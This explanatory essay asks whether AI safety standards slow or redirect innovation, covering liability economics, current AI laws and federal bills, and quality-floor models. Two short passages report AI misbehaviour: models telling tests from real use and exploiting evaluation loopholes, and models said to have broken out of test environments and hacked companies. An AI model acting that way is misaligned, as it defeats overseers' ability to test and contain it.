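# Do Minimum Safety Standards Slow AI Innovation or Redirect It?

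## What is a minimum safety standard, and how would it slow or redirect innovation?

A minimum safety standard bars firms from selling or releasing a product whose safety falls below a set level. Governments apply such standards to cars, food, medicines and nuclear reactors, and some have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. Economists treat them as one type of minimum quality standard, or quality floor, which can cover any aspect of a product's quality. They have argued for decades about whether firms invent less under a floor or invent different things.

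When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it described the model as its strongest. Two White House offices asked the company that month to limit access to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Washington had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access on 26 June and that officials approved each by name. After the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including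 those who defend computer networks.

Whether this was regulation is disputed. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the testing was voluntary. Licensing means that a firm or person needs official permission before selling. Approval regulation is the licensing of individual products, where the seller must show that each one meets a standard before it goes on sale, as a drug maker must with a new medicine. A pre-deployment requirement is any test, document or permission that a developer must complete before it releases or uses an AI model. GPT-5.6 faced none of these, according to the official account. In practice, OpenAI had to wait for a test before releasing the model to the public, as it would under approval regulation, but there was no written minimum standard and the government had not yet settled what counted as passing.

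### Four ways to write a standard

Suppose a regulator wants to stop AI models from helping criminals break into computers. A performance standard would set a required result, such as barring developers from releasing any model that completes more than a set share of test attacks. A design standard would specify how to build the product, for example by requiring every model to carry a particular kind of filter. A process standard would specify the steps a developer must follow, such as listing the hazards, choosing a control for each and checking that the controls work. A disclosure rule would require the developer to publish something, perhaps its test results, and leave buyers and the public to react. Strictly, only the performance standard sets a minimum level of safety, while the others set minimum requirements for things the regulator expects to produce safety.

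Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify the first three by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Process standards apply to planning, design standards to the work itself, and performance standards to the output. Disclosure rules are harder to classify. Some are meant to inform the public and others to make managers examine their own risks, and Coglianese and Lazer count the second kind as a simple process standard.

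Their example of a fuller one comes from meat processing. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to map its production line, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The plant chooses the limits. The department can inspect the plan and the records, but the plant needs no approval before it starts. So the content of a rule and the way a government enforces it are separate choices. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a 2018 report on hazardous industries, likewise treats permits and licences as one of several enforcement strategies, alongside inspections and penalties after the fact.

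The type of standard affects innovation because it determines how much room a firm has to comply in a new way. If a rule requires a particular valve, nobody profits from inventing a better one. Performance standards leave that room, which is why a presidential order has required US agencies since the early 1990s to prefer them where feasible, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (2012) recounts. But the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours performance standards, concedes that they bring uncertainty and measurement problems, whereas a firm that installs a prescribed design can be confident that it complies.

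AI safety is hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, but doubt that a uniform test can work for a model with thousands of uses. They also doubt design rules, since a ban on racial data does little if the model can infer race from postcodes. They therefore favour process standards. Testing has also become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This strengthens the case against relying on a single pass mark. It doesn't quite make the case for process standards, since a developer's own hazard analysis depends on many of the same tests, and Coglianese and Lazer themselves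 admit that nobody can say exactly what good management is.

### Why set a floor at all?

A minimum safety standard can help careful makers when buyers cannot judge quality. If a safe product costs $10 more to make and buyers can't tell it from an unsafe one, both sell at the same price and the careful maker earns $10 less per sale. A standard keeps the unsafe product off the market, so the careful maker no longer has to compete with it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a similar problem among firms that build products on top of AI models, where some firms exaggerate what their products can do.

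Better-informed buyers would not solve the problem of harm to third parties, which economists call an externality because it falls on people outside the sale. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI system bear some of the costs when it misbehaves. They therefore pay more for a safer system, which gives the provider a profit motive to invest in safety. Competition among those businesses generally raises that investment. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack is probably not one of the provider's customers.

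The third reason is that a firm cannot pay for damage larger than its assets. Lawyers call a firm that can't cover the damage it causes "judgment-proof". In principle, liability law makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even without a minimum standard. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability alone is enough.

### When liability is enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the first three mathematically.

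Let a firm spend x dollars on care, let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and let h be the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x)·h.

Let q be the chance that the victims sue, and y the firm's assets. A firm that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y).

The two expressions match when the firm is certain to be sued and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise, the firm acts as if the harm were smaller than it is.

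In Shavell's numerical example, a firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−x/10), and the harm an accident would cause varies across firms, spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. The most dangerous firm should spend about $92, which lowers its chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000. If it has only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, it acts as though the harm were $30,000 and spends about $80, so its chance of an accident is 1 in 3,000.

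A regulator could order it to spend more. But the regulator in the model cannot tell firms apart, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require each firm to spend $86.12, the level of care that suits the average harm of $55,000. The most dangerous firm still spends too little, and the safest, which ought to spend about $69, spends too much. This overspending is the waste that critics of minimum standards have in mind.

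| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best floor if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Floor | $86.12 |

The better liability works, the lower the floor should be. If a firm is certain to be sued for any harm it causes and has enough assets to pay for it, the best floor is zero, because liability alone produces the right level of care. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that adding it to the floor changes nothing. Between these extremes, Shavell finds that using both works better than using either alone. In his model, the best floor is low enough to bind only the firms that pose smaller risks, because the threat of suit already leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the floor requires.

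In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. The minimum standard should then rise if firms underestimate the danger, but the best minimum can again be zero if they overestimate it.

The largest developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) could pay damages of roughly $20 billion, the amount considered in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The paper notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. A smaller developer might be unable to pay, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any of these four companies. As for whether developers would be sued, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points to European reforms that recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to gather evidence and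 bring a claim.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, told AI companies in September 2026 to stop asking for an approval regime, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In Shavell's terms, this assumes that q, the probability of being sued, is close to one and that y, the company's assets, is large. That looks reasonable when a faulty product injures a known customer of a rich company, but poor when the victims of an attack cannot tell which model helped the attacker.

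Governments can also require every firm to hold minimum assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out parties with few assets even when their participation would benefit society. One example is a young company with a good idea but little money.

### What "slowing innovation" can mean

Excluding that young company would change who innovates, which is one of five outcomes that people conflate when they say a rule slows innovation. The rate of innovation is how much new technology appears in a given time. Timing is when a particular product arrives. Direction is what the new technology is for, such as safety rather than raw performance. The other two are where innovation happens and who does it, whether incumbents already in the market or entrants trying to join it.

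A rule can change one of these without changing the others. If every developer released every model thirteen days late, the number of models released per year would stay the same. It would fall only if each model depended on revenue or lessons from the previous one, because the delays would then add up.

Innovation can go in the wrong direction even when its rate looks healthy. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) note in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear power, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

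Less innovation isn't always a loss, either. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that inventors usually capture only part of the value they create, so markets tend to produce too little research. But markets can also reward racing to release a dangerous product first if someone else bears the harm.

A rule affects the five outcomes through four channels. The first is fixed compliance cost, which does not depend on sales. A hypothetical $2 million test adds $2 to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells a million and $200 for a firm that sells ten thousand, so it mostly affects who innovates. The second is cost per unit, such as the cost of a safety check on every answer a model gives. This affects large and small sellers alike. It raises prices, but it also redirects innovation by giving firms a reason to look for cheaper ways to be safe.

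Delay costs more in fast-moving fields. Suppose a product would earn $10 million a month for ten months, until a rival's better one replaces it. If a safety standard delays the launch by a month but doesn't delay the rival, the developer loses a tenth of that revenue. If the standard delays the rival too, the revenue mostly comes later.

Uncertainty about approval can stop projects before they start. Research that costs $40 million and would bring in $100 million is worth doing if approval is certain. At a 50 percent chance of approval, the expected profit falls from $60 million to $10 million. At 30 percent, the firm expects a loss and drops the project, and nobody sees the product it would have made. Yet a safety standard can also reduce uncertainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes. The risk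 of unpredictable lawsuits discourages entry and innovation, so a safety standard set in advance can increase both. That depends on whether firms can tell beforehand what will satisfy the regulator, which OpenAI could not do in June 2026.

### Measuring the effect

No single measure captures all five outcomes. Patents list dates, owners and subject classes, so they can show who is innovating and in what direction, but they omit whatever firms keep secret, and patent counts include trivial inventions along with great ones. Product launches show what reached buyers, but a count for one year cannot distinguish a cancelled product from a late one or measure quality. Start-up funding responds quickly and shows where new firms form, but it measures what investors expect and excludes research that large companies pay for themselves.

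Capability indices combine scores from many AI tests into one scale, so they come closest to directly measuring the frontier, but they share the faults of those tests. Bengio and colleagues call AI performance "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, and an average hides this. An index of raw ability also does not measure safety research, so a rule that moved engineers from capability to safety would look like a pure slowdown. And if the index covers only public models, a finished model awaiting clearance is missing from it, just like a model that has not been built.

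Even a perfect measure would not show what the rule caused, because innovation changes for many other reasons. The commonest remedy in the studies is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. Suppose one country adopts a floor, its neighbour does not, and researchers count product launches per year:

| | Before | After | Change |
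|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the floor | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Country without it | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 − 20 = −15, meaning that the first country had fifteen fewer launches a year because of the standard. Comparing only the first country before and after the standard would suggest that it did no harm, and comparing the two countries only afterward would suggest that it helped.

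That answer assumes that without the floor both countries would have gained twenty launches. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the first would have reached 125 and the loss is twenty. A worse problem arises when the rule affects the comparison group. If five of the neighbour's launches came from firms that moved there to escape the floor, the neighbour's own growth was only fifteen, the first country lost ten launches, and the two countries together lost five. The estimate of fifteen is then three times the true net loss because it counts relocated launches as lost.

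This method is hard to apply to frontier AI. A few developers offer the same models in many countries, so a rule in one large market can change what they build for every market, and researchers have trouble finding a group that the rule did not affect.

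## Which safety standards for AI are in force or proposed?

Most current AI safety laws require developers to write down how they manage risk, follow their own plans and publish the results. Very few set a level of safety that the model itself must reach. Two bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would change that. The SAFE AI Act would let the government write binding standards, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

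The laws are easiest to compare by what triggers them, what they require and when, and what happens if a developer doesn't comply. The usual trigger is a compute threshold, a number of training calculations ("operations") above which the law presumes that a model needs oversight. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because developers can count operations before they have a model to test.

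| Law | Trigger | Demand | When | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; above the threshold also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | From before release through the model's life | Fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Over 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Find, assess and reduce risks; report the results to the ministry | Throughout the model's life | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
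| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Report by release; serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with a state oversight office | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
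| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same, plus an outside audit | Much the same | Much the same |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the European Union, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea.

### Europe and South Korea

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026.

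The EU changed some of the Act's dates in 2026, after a Commission proposal of November 2025. The proposal was mainly to postpone the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Act sets no numerical safety threshold for models. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under the code, the developer defines in advance how much risk it would accept and proceeds only if the risk stays within that limit. In effect, the developer proposes its own minimum standard, although the Commission can object and, in a serious case, restrict or recall the model.

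South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, though the ministry promised at least a year without fines. It too leaves the developer to judge which risks are acceptable.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarizes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, what results would concern them, and how they would respond.

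In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. If governments regulate early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Singer and colleagues still consider the law a first step and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

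A law that fines developers for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a legal reason to promise little, or to promise vaguely. Suppose two developers test whether their models help a novice build a weapon. The cautious one promises not to release any model that raises the novice's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, and the lax one sets its limit at 40. The state can fine the cautious developer for releasing a model that raises the chance by 10 points, while the lax one can lawfully release a model that raises it by 35.

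Publicity is supposed to have the opposite effect, since customers, investors and journalists can read both frameworks. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves buyers to decide. On its face, the Illinois law does not let the state judge any model good or bad. The comparison is limited, though, because disclosure to buyers does little for third parties.

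New York nearly enacted a minimum safety standard for AI models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois lawmakers sent their bill to the governor on 26 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it has since become law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical in all three states, apart from the mandatory outside audit that Illinois added. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". GW Regulatory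 Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's Act. That seems right for frontier models, because a developer that has written a thorough framework to comply with the EU's Act has already done much of the work that California's law requires.

### Voluntary on paper

The federal government has so far relied on requests and promises. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that month, so a voluntary review can evidently delay a launch.

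The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of pledges by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The original text had four commitments but no dates, and the White House did not publish deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

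The "minimum internal standards" are each company's own, as in the state frameworks, and don't set a quality floor. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hired one on 31 December and received the report two years later would have met the hiring deadline.

### Three bills in Congress

The first serious federal bill of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June. It was a compromise that offered federal oversight in exchange for a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July they introduced the oversight part as the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national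 rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The other two bills are days old. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a shift Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

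| Bill | Trigger | Demand | When | On failure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger firms | Framework, model reports, audits, outside assessment | Model report by release; assessment at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Process standard with disclosure |
| SAFE AI | Frontier models | Meet safety standards set by government; admit government evaluators | Tests before internal or external use | Civil penalties; Commerce Secretary can block release | Floor |
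| MONITOR | Advanced models | Obtain approval, with checks by independent organisations | Before release | No approval, no release | Licence |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets developers' duties by size. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on it by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer must also publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer is large if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion for a "very large" developer, which must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research before it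 sold anything would not have the heavier duties.

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while in the outside assessment, a verification organisation judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The state laws mostly leave that second judgement to the public. The new regulator would also set minimum requirements for a framework's contents, so the lax developer in the earlier example would have less freedom in writing its own.

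"Good enough" has a definition in the bill. A model's safeguards must ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a model passes when

B > p·L.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion. Under a test that compares expected benefits with expected losses, a model with this risk passes if its expected benefits are $50 billion and fails if they are $5 billion. An ordinary minimum safety standard would treat both models alike because they are equally dangerous.

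The test also differs from Shavell's, which compares the cost of extra care with the harm it prevents. Suppose the $50 billion model's developer could halve the risk for $1 million. Shavell's rule would require this precaution because it saves $5 billion in expected losses, but the model passes under the bill's definition without it. Both tests also depend on p, which is hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened.

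The July text puts much of the pressure on verification organisations, which can lose their licences if models they have verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Large developers must register, pay a fee and renew the registration every year, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. This falls short of licensing because the developer only has to file a statement about its identity, owners and contacts, and no official judges the model before it goes on sale. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

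### Which would be a floor, and which a licence?

SAFE AI would set a true minimum, because models would have to meet government standards. Nobody knows yet how strict those standards would be. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

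The MONITOR bill would create a licence. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, and the bill adds a requirement for approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though the White House would presumably disagree, since it insists that no permission is required.

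A licence and a power to block have different effects when the regulator is overloaded. Suppose it can examine ten models a year and developers finish fifteen. The other five would have to wait under a licence, but could be released unexamined if the government only had the power to block releases. SAFE AI falls somewhere between, since government evaluators would test models before deployment, and its effect depends heavily on whether developers must wait for them to finish. Another bill, which its opponents blocked, would have required 45 days of access to a model before release. A fixed period like that limits the delay but does not on its own set a level of safety.

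SAFE AI also contains two provisions that go beyond a minimum standard. One would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would make it easier for victims to sue, which in Shavell's model would allow a lower minimum standard.

The other provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tested GPT-5.6, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These limits would slow innovation on purpose, whereas a safety standard might slow it as a side effect, so anyone who later measures the law's effect on the rate of innovation should count the two separately.

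### The case for and against

Supporters mostly argue from distrust of the industry. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, was milder, saying developers should show they have done their homework before their models are widely used. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards written by government. They also want Congress to set a "strong floor" that states may exceed. Jacobs uses the word in the same way, so in this debate "floor" may mean a minimum for state laws rather than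 a minimum level of safety for models.

One objection to fixed rules is that they become outdated. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He would prefer competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This is a serious argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against a regulator that can update its standards. Verifiers competing for clients also have a reason to be lenient, which is why the July text prohibits tying auditors' pay to their findings.

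Others object to the burden and to inconsistent rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as worried that overregulation would chill AI development, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has argued for relying on liability and the market instead. In a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Scott Peters backed the July FRONTIER Act because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The three state laws match closely, so the rules differ less than that phrase suggests, but the differences could grow if the new bills leave states free to add stricter rules.

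Some proposals would set federal rules for AI while limiting states' power to make their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions without listing them, so developers can adopt new methods but may not know what is enough. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

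Company positions have also changed. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023. By June 2026, the company was arguing against making government clearance the long-term default.

None of the three federal bills has become law, and SAFE AI was still a discussion draft in early December. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

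## What does a quality floor do to prices, quality and the number of firms?

The SAFE AI bill would let the government decide how strict its safety standards are, and economic theory suggests that their effects depend heavily on that choice. In an influential model of a market with two firms, a low quality floor benefits every buyer and leads even the better firm, which already complies, to improve its product. A somewhat higher floor drives the weaker firm out and leaves buyers with a monopoly. Before economists studied firms that choose their quality, they studied the simpler question of why good sellers leave a market in which buyers can't judge quality.

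### When buyers can't see quality

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) built on George Akerlof's argument that hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose four doctors offer a treatment that is worth $100, $200, $300 or $400 to a patient, from the worst doctor to the best. In the same order, the doctors could earn $80, $140, $210 and $290 in other work. Patients can't tell them apart, so they pay what the treatment is worth on average. With all four doctors working, the average is $250, so the best one leaves for the $290 job. The average falls to $200, and the next best leaves for $210. The two worst doctors remain and charge $150.

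Those two create $80 more in value than they would have earned elsewhere. A floor that bars only the worst doctor raises this gain to $260, because the average among the other three is $300, which is enough to keep them all. But a floor that also barred the $200 doctor would cut the gain to $200.

Leland's own version has sellers spread evenly over qualities from 0 to 1. A seller of quality q could earn R(q) elsewhere, and R rises with q. If everyone up to quality q* stays, average quality is q*/2, and the market settles where

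R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*).

The price buyers will pay, p, rises with average quality and falls as more sellers compete. A quality floor at m raises average quality to (q* + m)/2 but cuts the number of sellers to q* − m.

The blog Healthcare Economist, which works through the equations, lists three conditions under which the gain is largest: buyers care a lot about differences in quality, they keep buying when the price rises, and better quality costs sellers little. The last two matter because the floor works partly by raising the price, which brings better sellers back. The blog suggests that medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third.

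Leland also expected a profession that sets its own floor to set it too high. In the example, suppose the profession bars everyone but the two best doctors, and patients competing for appointments pay $75 above the average value of treatment. The two doctors then charge $425 each and together earn $350 more than they could elsewhere, compared with $260 more for the three doctors under the lower floor. The profession gains $90 from the stricter rule, but society loses the $60 of value that the excluded doctor would have created.

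### Would a higher price bring in better sellers?

Leland's argument assumes that better sellers have better alternatives. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, assumed that they have worse ones. Under that assumption, low prices no longer drive out the best sellers first. Metzger found that licensing isn't always desirable, so hidden quality alone doesn't justify a floor.

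Berk and van Binsbergen (2017), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, go further and argue that standards harm buyers in the professions they study. Buyers know that some professionals are charlatans, who sell a skill they lack, so buyers pay less and on average get what they pay for. If a licence reduces the risk of hiring a charlatan, the price rises by just enough to cancel the benefit. But the licence also leaves fewer sellers, which raises the price further and makes buyers worse off. Telling buyers who the charlatans are also harms buyers, because it too leaves fewer sellers.

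The two theories differ on who enters the market when the price rises. In the doctors example, a higher price brought back the two best doctors. Berk and van Binsbergen assume that everyone with the skill already works in the profession, so a higher price attracts only more charlatans. They defend this assumption for scarce skills and, because training takes years, for the short run in other professions. The assumption seems to fit surgeons better than manufacturers, who can often improve a product if buyers will pay for it.

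Another policy may work better than a quality floor, even where a floor is better than doing nothing. In *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, Chambers and Weiss (1990) consider growers of oranges whose quality neither buyers nor the government can verify. Better oranges cost more to grow, so a government could pay growers in a way that leads the best of them to reveal themselves by producing less. This only works if the worst growers produce at least as much as everyone else, which rules out banning them. Chambers and Weiss conclude that a floor is never part of the best feasible policy under these conditions. But their result has little bearing on a regulator that can test the product, and one that can't would struggle to enforce a floor anyway.

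A certificate, a more familiar alternative, marks products that meet a standard without banning the rest. Buehler and Schuett, in *Certification and Minimum Quality Standards*, find that certification does more good than a floor when few buyers can judge quality, because it discourages fewer firms from entering. Macedoni (2021), in *Asymmetric Information, Quality, and Regulations*, models a market with many firms and finds that either tool can help, provided better quality doesn't raise prices too much. Neither result covers harm to third parties.

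### Two firms that choose their quality

In those models, each seller's quality is fixed and the floor determines who may sell. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, instead lets firms choose their quality and assumes that buyers can see it. The products are vertically differentiated, meaning all buyers rank them the same way but some will pay more for quality than others.

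*Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* (Chen and Serfes, 2011) sets out a two-firm model simple enough to solve. Buyers differ in their taste for quality, t, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer with taste t values a product of quality s at t·s. Developing that product has a one-time cost of s²/2, and making each copy costs nothing. The firms choose their qualities and then their prices.

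Let the better product have quality H and price P, and the weaker one quality L and price p. A buyer is indifferent between them when t·H − P = t·L − p, which means that t = (P − p)/(H − L). Buyers with a stronger taste than that choose the better product. Those with a weaker taste choose the other one as long as t is at least p/L, and the rest buy nothing. The two firms' revenues are therefore

P·[1 − (P − p)/(H − L)] and p·[(P − p)/(H − L) − p/L].

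Each firm sets the price that maximises its own revenue, taking the other's price as given. That leads to P = (p + H − L)/2 for the better firm and p = P·L/(2H) for the weaker one. Solving the two equations together gives

P = 2H(H − L)/(4H − L)

p = L(H − L)/(4H − L).

Both prices fall as the gap H − L narrows. If the products were equally good, buyers would choose the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero.

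The weaker firm therefore has a reason to stay well behind. At these prices, its revenue is HL(H − L)/(4H − L)², which is highest when L is four-sevenths of H. The weaker firm would stop there even if quality were free, and because quality costs money, it stops much sooner. Without a floor, the firms settle on qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048, so the better product is more than five times as good. The units are arbitrary, but quality equals what the keenest buyer would pay. If one unit is $1,000, the better product is worth $253 to that buyer and its price of 0.108 is $108.

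### What the floor changes

Now suppose the government sets a floor. Solving the same equations for three levels of the floor gives these results. Where two numbers appear, the better firm's comes first.

| Floor | Quality | Price | Potential buyers served | Profit | Total development spending | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253, 0.048 | 0.108, 0.010 | 79% | 0.0244, 0.0015 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
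| 0.06 | 0.255, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.012 | 80% | 0.0225, 0.0014 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 0.095 | 0.264, 0.095 | 0.093, 0.017 | 82% | 0.0162, 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 50% | 0.0313 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Buyers' gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is what the products are worth to the people who buy them, minus what they pay.

A floor of 0.06 forces the weaker firm to improve its product by about a quarter. The better firm responds by improving its own product to restore some of the quality gap. But further improvements cost more at higher quality, so it raises its quality by only about a sixth as much as the weaker firm does. The gap still narrows, the firms compete harder on price, and the better product becomes cheaper.

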